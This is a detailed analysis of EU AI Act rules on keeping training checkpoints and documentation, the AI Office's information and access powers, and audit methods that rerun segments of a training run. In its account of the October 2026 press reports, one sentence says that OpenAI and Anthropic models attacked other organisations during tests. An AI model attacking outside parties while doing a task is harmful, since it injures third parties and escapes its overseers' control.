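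These gradients come from the version of the model that the team is testing, so they don't record what each example did during training. In the toy model from the beginning, training on example A and then on example B ends at a weight of 3.5. An evaluator who computes the gradients there gets −6.5 for A and 1.5 for B, but the gradients that moved the weight during training were −10 and 3. The evaluator's figures indicate how further training on each example would change the finished model.

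The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. An evaluator who wants to search the training data for texts on biological weapons would therefore have a good case for access. The case would be weaker if the evaluator wanted to check the provider's claims about how it trained the model, unless the answer affects a systemic risk.

Evaluators also get access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model that isn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. The Code expects access to a helpful-only version only "if it exists". This version may be the closest the Code comes to giving people outside the company an intermediate checkpoint. If the provider trains the model to be helpful first and to refuse second, the helpful-only version may be the checkpoint between the two stages, and comparing it with the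 finished model shows what the last stage changed. But a provider can also create a helpful-only version on a separate branch, or by training the refusals out of the finished model, and then it was never a stage of the released model.

Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must receive adequate access, information and time on the same terms. A signatory can do without them if its model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if the signatory searched early and found no one qualified. Measure 3.5 provides for external evaluators to have free access, after release, to the most capable released version and its counterpart with the fewest mitigations, including chains of thought where available. The measure does not list gradients or training data.

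### The registry of stored weights

To protect unreleased weights, Appendix 4.2 calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store them, or another measure that achieves the same accountability over copies. The European Commission treats a halfway checkpoint as a stage of the same model, so a signatory would have reason to include its checkpoints.

Such a registry could show an auditor where to look, but it needn't show much more, because its purpose is to account for copies that somebody might steal. An entry such as "storage cluster 4" would cover 300 checkpoints without listing their training steps. The appendix also doesn't require the signatory to keep an entry after deleting the weights.

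Early checkpoints may fall outside the registry. Commitment 6, to which the appendix belongs, exempts any model less capable than a model whose weights the public can download. The glossary treats each version of a model separately for this comparison. On a literal reading, a checkpoint from the first tenth of pretraining would be exempt if a more capable open model existed, as one usually would. The registry would then mainly cover later, more capable checkpoints, although an auditor studying how a behaviour first arose might need the early ones.

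Commitment 6 also requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The drafters thus accepted deletion as a normal way for protection to end, and the security rules give companies a reason to delete checkpoints. Each late checkpoint a company keeps is another set of weights to encrypt and guard, and one from the last week of training might be almost as useful to a thief as the finished model.

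### Whether the lifecycle duty implies keeping earlier models

None of these provisions expressly requires a signatory to keep an intermediate checkpoint. One could still try to derive that duty from the Act's emphasis on the whole lifecycle. Systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*. Under another recital, providers should assess and mitigate these risks continuously. The European Commission counts the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, so the duty to assess and mitigate risks already applies when the model is a tenth of the way through pre-training.

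The assessment at that early point may later prove wrong, either because researchers develop a better test or because the released model causes an incident that seems to originate in training. To correct the assessment, the provider needs the model as it was then. A provider that deleted that version cannot make the correction and has arguably failed in a continuing duty.

The Code offers some support for this. Its preamble says that information about the causes of a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a signatory learns of the incident, so signatories should start keeping records beforehand. After an incident, they must provide a root cause analysis that includes the factors behind the model's outputs. Samwald and colleagues also want the commitments interpreted in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

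A requirement to assess a model is weak support for a requirement to keep it. A provider can assess a model a tenth of the way through pretraining by testing it at that point. Once the provider deletes that checkpoint, nobody can steal or misuse it, so it poses no risk that would need a new assessment. If a better test becomes available later, the provider can run it on the current model. The European Commission accepts a combination of ongoing measures and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions, none of which requires keeping past versions. For incidents, the Code's preamble concerns relevant information, and the contributing factors the Code names are inputs and safeguard failures. A recital to the Act can guide how an article is interpreted, but it can't create a duty by itself.

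The passage on secure deletion supports the same reading, since it would be odd for the drafters to accept deletion in one commitment and implicitly forbid it in another. This isn't conclusive, because the Code cannot narrow the Act. But the Commission has confirmed the Code as adequate, so it would have difficulty fining a signatory for deleting checkpoints in the way the Code provides for.

The better reading is therefore that the Code imposes no general duty to keep checkpoints, though the lifecycle argument has some force in a narrower case. If the deception score jumps from 1 to 6 per cent at a trigger point, Measure 1.2 commits the signatory to taking the result into account and, where appropriate, extending its assessment. Deleting the checkpoint immediately would make the extended assessment harder, so the signatory arguably has to keep it until the assessment is complete. Practice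 could also change what the Code requires, because signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. If leading companies came to rely on stored checkpoints to assess risk, a signatory that routinely deleted its own would have to explain why its method was good enough.

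## How long the file is kept and what the AI Office can demand

Article 53 requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date but does not specify how long they must retain it. The ten-year period comes from the Code of Practice and Article 54, neither of which covers every provider.

### Where the ten years come from

Measure 1.1 of the Code's Transparency Chapter sets the ten-year period for superseded versions of the Model Documentation Form. In the Safety and Security Chapter, Measure 10.1 sets a minimum of ten years for the extra records required for a model with systemic risk, and Measure 9.4 sets a minimum of five years for records of serious incidents. A company accepts these periods by signing the relevant chapter. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it has accepted ten years for its descriptions of evaluations and mitigations, but not for the Form.

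Article 54 is binding law, but it applies only to providers established outside the EU. Before placing a model on the market, they must appoint an authorised representative inside the EU. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative's tasks under the written mandate must include verifying that the provider has drawn up the Annex XI documentation and keeping a copy available to the authorities for ten years after the model reached the market. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

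A provider can less easily rewrite an old file unnoticed when someone else holds a copy. But Article 54 refers only to "the technical documentation" and doesn't mention superseded versions, so a representative who replaced the old file at each update would arguably comply. The article also doesn't specify who holds the copy after a representative resigns.

| Provider | Source of the ten years for the Annex XI file | Superseded versions |
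|---|---|---|
| Signatory of the Transparency Chapter, inside the EU | Measure 1.1 | Covered |
| Signatory of the Transparency Chapter, outside the EU | Measure 1.1, and Article 54 through the representative | Covered by Measure 1.1 |
| Non-signatory outside the EU | Article 54 through the representative | Not expressly covered |
| Non-signatory inside the EU | None | Not covered |
| Provider of an exempt open model | None, since it owes no such file | Not applicable |

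Meta, which signed none of the chapters, belongs in the third row if its American parent company is the provider.

A European company that hasn't signed the Code has more reason to keep the file than the fourth row suggests. It must hand over an up-to-date file on request, so it needs to keep one for at least as long as the model is on the market. If it kept the file for less time than the Code specifies, it would also have one more departure from the Code to explain to the Commission.

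After withdrawal, the company may still need the file to defend itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs evaluations and fines, gives the Commission five years to fine a provider, counted from the conduct in question or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue (a preliminary exchange with the AI Office) restarts the five years. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time a case spends before the Court of Justice.

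### The dates for one model

The following timeline is for an invented model with systemic risk whose provider has signed the whole Code.

| Date | Event | Effect on the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The provider saves a checkpoint halfway through pretraining | No retention period applies to the checkpoint |
| 1 October 2026 | The model reaches the EU market with version 1 of the Form | The ten years start |
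| 5 October 2026 | The provider deletes the March checkpoint | The Form stays on file, with anything it contains about checkpoints |
| 1 April 2028 | Version 2 of the Form replaces version 1 | Version 1 stays on file until 1 October 2036 |
| 1 June 2033 | A serious incident occurs, and the provider documents it the same day | The incident record stays on file until at least 1 June 2038 |
| 1 February 2034 | The provider withdraws the model | The dates don't change |
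| 1 October 2036 | The ten years end | The provider may delete both versions of the Form and the Measure 10.1 records |

The ten years start when the model is placed on the market, so the provider has to keep later records for less time. If it had replaced version 2 in April 2032, it would have had to keep version 2 for only four and a half years after that. The ten years arguably wouldn't restart for a fine-tuned release from 2032, because the Commission counts later training by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Since the incident record outlasts the Form by 20 months, someone who reopened the incident in 2037 might find no description of how the provider trained the model.

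All these periods apply to documents, not to the checkpoints and data they describe, so the provider in the example can delete its March checkpoint four days after release.

Documentation has to be kept for less time for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, because the European Commission applies the rules to them only from 2 August 2027. For example, a signatory that released a model on 1 March 2024 has to have the file ready by August 2027 and, counting from release, may discard superseded versions on 1 March 2034, so the duty lasts six years and seven months. The signatory may also write the description more than three years after the training run, using the surviving logs and notebooks.

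### What makers of high-risk systems must keep

Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market or goes into service. The same period applies to the documentation of the provider's quality management system and its declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Since the legislators wrote this period into Article 18 but not Article 53, it is difficult to argue that Article 53 implies the same ten-year duty.

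Annex IV, which lists what the documentation of a high-risk system must contain, includes "test logs and all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible. Annex XI requires a description of the testing process and, for models with systemic risk, detailed results, but it does not require logs. A signed log is better evidence than a summary written afterwards, because a named person has vouched for it on a known date.

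The advantage is small for information about the course of training. The logs in Annex IV come from tests of the system, so a provider that tests only the finished product will have logs only of that. Annex IV requires descriptions of the training data, while Article 74 gives the supervising authorities access to the data sets themselves where they need it for their tasks. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that a system generates automatically, generally for at least six months, but these record its use rather than its training.

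The amending package has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security. Once the rules apply, a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model will have to keep signed test logs for the tool, while the model's provider keeps descriptions.

### Asking for a data log

The AI Office can ask for more than the file. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may request the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

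A data log that still exists could well qualify. Suppose a provider states in its Form that it introduced licensed books only in the last tenth of pretraining. If that is false, the documentation is inaccurate and the provider has not properly met its duty under Article 53. A log of which files went into which batch would show whether the statement is true, so the AI Office could argue that it needs the log to assess compliance. The provider could reply that a configuration file would show this just as well. It could also object if its Form contained no statement that could be checked against the log, and this objection is stronger when the Form is less specific.

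It is less clear that Article 91 covers checkpoints. A checkpoint is a computer file that contains information in a loose sense, but the Act has a separate article on access to models, with its own conditions. The Commission would have difficulty justifying a request for weights under Article 91 alone. It could still ask for information about checkpoints, such as which ones exist, which training steps they come from, and how they scored in tests.

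The most useful early request would be for an inventory of the surviving checkpoints, logs and data, along with the provider's deletion policy. This list takes little work to produce, and it commits the provider to an answer. If the provider left out checkpoints it had stored, it would have supplied incomplete information.

### Getting access to a checkpoint

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate those risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may request access to the model through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

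Source code alone would be of limited use to a trajectory auditor, because it would show how the software shuffled the data and when it saved checkpoints, but not what a model had learned by step 40,000. The implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allows broader access. The European Commission lists access to the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model. Access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

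The regulation doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, but there is a good argument that it covers them. It entitles the Commission to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs, and the Commission treats a checkpoint as a stage of that model. If the provider's engineers can load the checkpoint from step 40,000, employee-level access would let the AI Office load it too. A provider could point out that Article 92 concerns the model it placed on the market, and that the references to hosting infrastructure and interaction suggest a finished model in operation. The access must also be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. An official who wanted to know whether the released model helps users make weapons wouldn't obviously need an earlier checkpoint. The case for access would be much stronger if the official wanted to know whether a dangerous behaviour began before or after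 post-training.

The wording fits other parts of a training transcript less well. The "system state" seems to mean the state of the running model, such as its activations, rather than the optimiser's stored averages from a past step. Training data and rollouts aren't on the list. The list is not exhaustive, but Article 91 looks like the safer basis for requesting a data log.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, either from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. That may rule out some people with experience of large training runs, because providers are often their clients. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as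 far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The provider then couldn't see which checkpoints or prompts interested the evaluators.

None of this applies to a research model that never reaches the market, so a company could presumably abandon a model that behaved badly in training without having to give the AI Office access to its checkpoints.

### Deleting a checkpoint before anyone asks

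Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 forbids a provider from deleting material that the AI Office has not yet requested, and the implementing regulation has no clause on preserving records. A company that deletes each checkpoint after 30 days under a routine policy therefore breaks no express rule, unless it is a signatory still assessing a risk found at that checkpoint.

A request changes the position. European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine:

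- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, which covers corrective steps such as restricting or withdrawing a model;
- failing to give access for an evaluation under Article 92.

In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. A provider that deleted a checkpoint after receiving a request for it would have trouble denying intent or negligence.

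A provider's duty to keep checkpoints just before a request is less clear. Suppose the AI Office opens a structured dialogue about deception in a model on 1 March, the provider's software deletes the relevant checkpoint on 15 March, and the request for access arrives on 1 April, when the provider can no longer grant it. The Commission could argue that the provider was negligent because it should have expected the request. The provider could answer that it had no duty to keep the checkpoint on 15 March.

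The Commission could try to prevent this with interim measures, which the implementing regulation allows before formal proceedings begin. The regulation gives keeping a model off the market as an example, and its wording doesn't rule out an order to preserve weights. But the Commission would need a preliminary finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An official who only wanted to check a description of training would rarely have both. It would be simpler to send a request naming the checkpoints when the dialogue starts, since the Act doesn't require a dialogue before a request.

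The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that would be €600 million, far more than the cost of storing checkpoints. But the Commission can fine a provider for losing evidence only if the provider had a duty to preserve it. Without the checkpoint, the Commission would have to prove by other means that a description was inaccurate, so a short retention period favours a provider that has something to hide.

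Employees may also provide evidence. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announces a confidential tool that people who work with model providers can use to report possible violations. An engineer could use it to report that the file misdescribes a training run, ideally before the relevant checkpoints are deleted.

### The first requests, August 2026

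The AI Office first used Article 91 in the last full week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week", and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on Wednesday 26 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives the date as Monday 24 August, which fits Virkkunen's statement. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which cannot be right because the Euractiv article had already appeared. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn message Virkkunen posted that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

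The requests covered two subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that these concerned how the companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content, or had not answered informal enquiries, how they comply with EU copyright rules. MLex reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission's spokesman used "more than 30" for both subjects together, so that may be the total number of companies.

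In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an AI Office official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including through the public summary of their training data. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not perform "content-level audits" of the summaries, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel. A trajectory auditor would need to do such an audit to check whether the data matched the description.

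The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that a spokesman used similar words when he declined to name the recipients. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems the AI Office supervises, a company need not answer a simple request. Article 91 has no such exemption for general-purpose models and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". In practice, the Commission seems to follow an unanswered request with a second one before a fine becomes possible, according to Euractiv.

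In October the press reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the safety questions. Their models had attacked other organisations during tests that summer (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents. By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

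The subjects that officials have made public do not include checkpoints, data order or the record of a training run. They are consistent with an office that is starting with duties the Act spells out. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

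The AI Office is preparing to test models itself. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German news site Heise. The AI Office's staff is small for the task. It has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Testing a stored checkpoint would take a few specialists and some rented chips, but repeating part of a frontier training run would take hardware on a scale that few organisations outside the AI companies have.

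## An audit that checks whether the claimed training run took place

The provider in the earlier example says it added licensed books only in the last tenth of pretraining, after training on web pages and code. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original and wouldn't settle whether the claim is true, because on real hardware even an honest rerun ends at different weights. Researchers have therefore worked on a check that needs less compute, in which the provider keeps checkpoints and data, and the auditor repeats a few short stretches of training between checkpoints.

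### Repeating short stretches of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed this method in *Proof-of-Learning* for two other purposes. A company could use it to prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own, or to check training done for it on other people's computers. In both cases one party, the prover, gives records of the run to another, the verifier.

The prover saves the weights every *k* steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the step size. If the prover claims to have started from random weights, the verifier runs a statistical test on the first checkpoint. In the experiments, the smaller network's weights failed this test after only about seven training steps. A prover that started from an existing model must also supply that model's training record.

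The verifier then loads a checkpoint, trains for *k* steps on the recorded batches and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint. If the distance is below a set tolerance, the segment passes. Jia and colleagues have the verifier repeat the segments with the largest changes in weights, because honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, while a forger who has skipped some of the work will often need a large change somewhere.

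The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 78,000 steps. The error is the distance between the original and repeated results, divided by the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating the entire ResNet-20 run from the same initial weights and with the same batches gave an error of 0.955, so the result was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model. Repeating single steps gave an error of 0.001. With a checkpoint every 390 steps, or one per pass over the data, the error stayed well below 1. Many engineers already save checkpoints that often.

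### The training transcript

Jia and colleagues designed their check against someone who wants to use fewer resources than the original training took. A provider that misdescribes its data did train the model, has the true records, and may be willing to put a lot of resources into producing false ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder problem with a protocol in which the provider gives the verifier the whole training transcript (the data in order, code, settings, seeds and checkpoints), with details of the hardware and software where these matter.

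The verifier has to establish that the checkpoints resulted from training on the stated data, and rule out that the provider has found some other dataset that would lead to the same final weights. In the toy model from the beginning, training on example A and then on example B took the weight from 0 to 3.5. A single invented example with the right answer 7 also takes it from 0 to 3.5, in one step. A provider that wanted to hide A and B could present the invented example instead, and every rerun of this false account would still end at 3.5.

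Choi and colleagues prevent this by taking away the provider's freedom to choose the initial weights and the data order. The provider computes the seed from the data:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ∘ H(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ H(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*),

where H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins the hashes into one string, and *r* is a short random number that lets the provider run several experiments on the same data. Publicly known generators then turn *s* into the initial weights and the shuffled order. If the provider later changes one comma in one document, the seed changes, and the new order has nothing to do with the one that produced the checkpoints. The provider also can't tailor examples to steer the weights, because it has to fix all the data before it knows what the weights will be at any step.

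The provider in the example at the start of this section could not shuffle all its data together, because it saved the books for last. The protocol allows for this. The provider hashes the web pages and code, trains on them, and then computes a new seed from the books. If an engineer skips 200 batches after a jump in the loss, the run departs from the seeded order, and the transcript would have to include the departure. The provider has to adopt the scheme before training begins, because nobody can add a seed of this kind to a finished run.

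### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

Rerunning segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues first screen every segment with a cheaper test. A model usually predicts text that it has just trained on a little better than similar text that it has never seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorisation as

M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on *d*.

The verifier calculates how much this value rises between consecutive checkpoints. Suppose the loss on a document falls from 3.12 at checkpoint 8 to 3.00 at checkpoint 9, while the average held-out loss falls only from 3.12 to 3.10. Memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.10, which suggests that the model trained on the document between those checkpoints.

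One document is weak evidence, so the verifier samples many. It estimates the median rise at checkpoint 9 across all the training data, then counts how many documents from the claimed segment exceed that median. If the claimed order were unrelated to the real one, about half would. If 65 out of 100 do, the probability of getting at least that many by chance is about 0.2 per cent.

A variant of the test checks for data that the provider claims to have used but actually skipped. The verifier finds the score below which 10 per cent of held-out examples fall. If only 4 per cent of the claimed training examples fall below that score, at most about 40 per cent of the claimed examples (4 divided by 10) can be missing from the training. The true share may be far lower, since some examples score low even after honest training.

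For the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens in 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used three Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, because the research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of the models' training data. On average, memorisation of a segment of training data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then faded. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the weight updates become small.

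The tests are cheap. The verifier samples 1 per cent of the data and needs four sets of loss calculations, each at about a third of the cost of training on the same examples:

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 per cent of the original compute.

This figure does not include rerunning any segment, and some deceptions can only be detected by a rerun. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to a single segment, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent program code. The memorisation test did not detect the added data, because a verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. But the distance between the two neighbouring checkpoints was suspiciously large, and a rerun produced weights measurably different from those reported.

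These checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or a backdoor planted with a few examples. An auditor would therefore have a good chance of exposing a provider that had trained on books throughout the run, but would be very unlikely to find one undeclared book.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which many behaviours of interest may arise. The model generates its rollouts during training, so the provider can't hash them beforehand to compute a seed.

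### How many segments to repeat

Suppose the checkpoints divide a run into 1,000 equal segments and the provider's account is false for 50 of them, or 5 per cent. The verifier picks 60 segments at random and repeats them. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of hitting an honest segment, so the probability of catching at least one false segment is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

The exact figure is slightly higher because the verifier never picks the same segment twice. The audit uses 60/1,000, or 6 per cent, of the original compute.

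The same 60 reruns are much less likely to catch smaller deceptions. If ten of the 1,000 segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 45 per cent, and if only one is false it is 6 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single false segment, the verifier would have to repeat 950 segments. Random sampling can therefore show that most of an account is true, but it can't rule out a false record of one particular week. For this reason, Choi and colleagues combine random picks with segments flagged by tests that need less computation. The random picks are still necessary because if a provider added data to every segment, none would stand out from its neighbours.

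Repeating six per cent of a 5 × 10^25 FLOP run would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is thirty times the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. At the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes for an H100 chip, 1,000 chips would need about ten weeks. The segments don't depend on one another, so a verifier with more chips could repeat them in parallel.

The provider has to store more if it wants reruns to take little compute. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full training state takes about 1.4 terabytes, and 1,000 of them take 1.4 petabytes. A provider that saved only 18 states, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would need far less space, but repeating even one segment would take more than 5 per cent of the compute used for the whole run.

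In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the sampling formula with measurements. They trained small networks, fabricated the final part of some runs, and had a verifier repeat ten random segments of each. When 10 per cent of a run was fabricated, at most 35 per cent of the forgeries should have passed according to the formula (0.9^10). Between 31 and 49 per cent did, depending on the type of network. Most of the excess was probably due to chance in which segments were drawn. One run passed even though the verifier had picked the segment in which honest training stopped, because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine and the remaining error fell within the tolerance.

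The whole *SciCheck* procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, because the verifier also trains a reference model. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds. But the largest network tested had about 500,000 weights, about 1/250 as many as GPT-2, so the results are weak evidence of how much computation checking a commercial language model would take or how reliable the check would be.

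### Why an honest rerun differs

The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and chips with different numbers of cores split it differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that three types of Nvidia chip produced different models from the same code, data order and seed. Repeating the run on the same type of chip produced the same model, though the settings that make this possible can slow training down.

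Their remedy is to calculate at higher precision than the model needs and to round after each intermediate computation, such as a layer of the network. Small discrepancies then usually disappear, except in values close to a rounding boundary. If the provider's chip computes 2.5001 and the auditor's computes 2.4999, rounding to whole numbers gives 3 and 2, and the two runs begin to diverge. To prevent this, the provider logs that it rounded up, and the auditor rounds up too. The provider logs a direction only for values near a boundary, because copying the direction elsewhere can create errors. For example, if the provider rounds 2.9999 up to 3, an auditor who also rounds up would turn 3.0001 into 4.

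Srivastava and colleagues used this method to reproduce two training runs exactly across all three chip types. One was a full run of an image classifier with 23 million weights, and the other was a fine-tuning run of GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as usual for the auditor.

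With exact agreement, the two parties don't have to argue about a tolerance, and they can compare hashes instead of weights. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half in which the disagreement began, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the first disputed segment. In this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, but there is no obvious reason the rounding log wouldn't also work for a sample of segments.

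Scaling up would be difficult. The log for GPT-2 took about 18 megabytes per step, but each step covered only 512 tokens. In Srivastava and colleagues' formula, the log grows with the amount of data processed, so the 8.8 billion tokens in Choi and colleagues' experiment would require roughly 300 terabytes of rounding decisions, even though the model's weights are small enough to fit on a memory stick. The auditor uses only a tiny fraction of these entries, so a way to predict which ones would help a great deal. Srivastava and colleagues also leave training across many machines to future work, and providers train all large language models that way.

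### What a passed audit is worth

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model honestly. Nguyen and colleagues report that later researchers have disproved this by showing that people can use less computation to construct logs that pass the original check.

The sampling calculation is also affected, because it assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier repeats it. If half of the false segments passed, the probability of detection in the example above would drop from 95 to 78 per cent. If a forger could make all of them pass, the probability would be zero, however many segments the verifier repeated.

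Choi and colleagues designed their fixed seeds and memorisation tests partly in response, and they report that the combination catches every attack published by 2023. But they describe their methods as heuristics and offer no proof that a more sophisticated forgery would fail. Srivastava and colleagues object that models may not always memorise recent data as the memorisation test requires.

A failed audit is much more informative than a passed one. If repeated reruns of a segment agree with one another but end far from the reported checkpoint, something in the transcript is wrong, and the provider has to explain it. If everything passes, the auditor knows that the account is consistent with a large body of evidence that would be laborious to fake. That is still much more than a written description offers, and more than a log of losses and gradient sizes offers. Nguyen and colleagues filled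 the missing parts of fabricated runs with slightly altered statistics from genuine training, and none of their three detectors did much better than chance at telling the fabricated runs from honest ones.

The auditor does have one advantage, which is that the provider must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests the auditor will use (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). The auditor could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. A company that risks its reputation and a large fine may not want to submit a forged transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass.

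### Committing to records without disclosing them

Few providers would hand their training data to an outsider during the run. Hashes let them delay disclosure without being able to rewrite the record. As training proceeds, the provider deposits a hash of each batch and checkpoint with a third party, or publishes the hashes with a date. Years later, an auditor can check any checkpoint the provider hands over against its hash.

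The provider can combine the hashes into one value and publish only that. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, called the Merkle root. The root is 32 bytes with a common hash function, and it commits the provider to every file underneath. To reveal one checkpoint out of 1,000 and keep the other 999 private, the provider gives the auditor that checkpoint and about ten intermediate hashes, and the auditor recomputes the root.

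The verifier has to choose the segments after the provider has committed to them, or the provider could train honestly on just those segments. *SciCheck* derives the choice from a random value that doesn't exist until after the commitment. Nguyen and colleagues have not yet implemented the public ledger for these commitments. They also found that if the verifier announces its picks as the run proceeds and the provider knows how many there will be, the provider can safely fabricate everything after the last one.

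A hash shows that a file existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the file is genuine, because a provider can hash an invented checkpoint as easily as a real one. A hash also doesn't preserve the file. *SciCheck* lets the prover delete all the segments that the verifier didn't pick, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. This suits a single check soon after training, but an official with a new question three years later would have only hashes for the deleted checkpoints, which can't be used without the files.

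Shavit proposes that the eventual disclosure take place on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The provider loads the real data and checkpoints there. Software then confirms that they match the hashes and reruns the chosen segments, and only the results leave the cluster.

### Who could carry it out

Such clusters don't exist yet, at least not for this purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed ways for governments to check one another's AI projects, including partial reruns. They call the necessary trusted infrastructure "a tall order" and estimate that the vast majority of the methods they discuss need years of research and development. However, they had hostile states in mind, and they note that more access can often make up for missing technology. A regulator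 that can enter a company's premises, question its staff and fine it has an easier task than a rival government.

An auditor with little hardware might have the provider do most of the computation. Choi and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that the auditor ask the provider to repeat a segment of training and save checkpoints more often. If the provider repeated 1,000 steps and saved every tenth state, the auditor could choose two consecutive checkpoints and repeat only the ten steps between them. Repeating ten steps of a frontier model's training would still require a cluster large enough to hold the model, but only for a short time.

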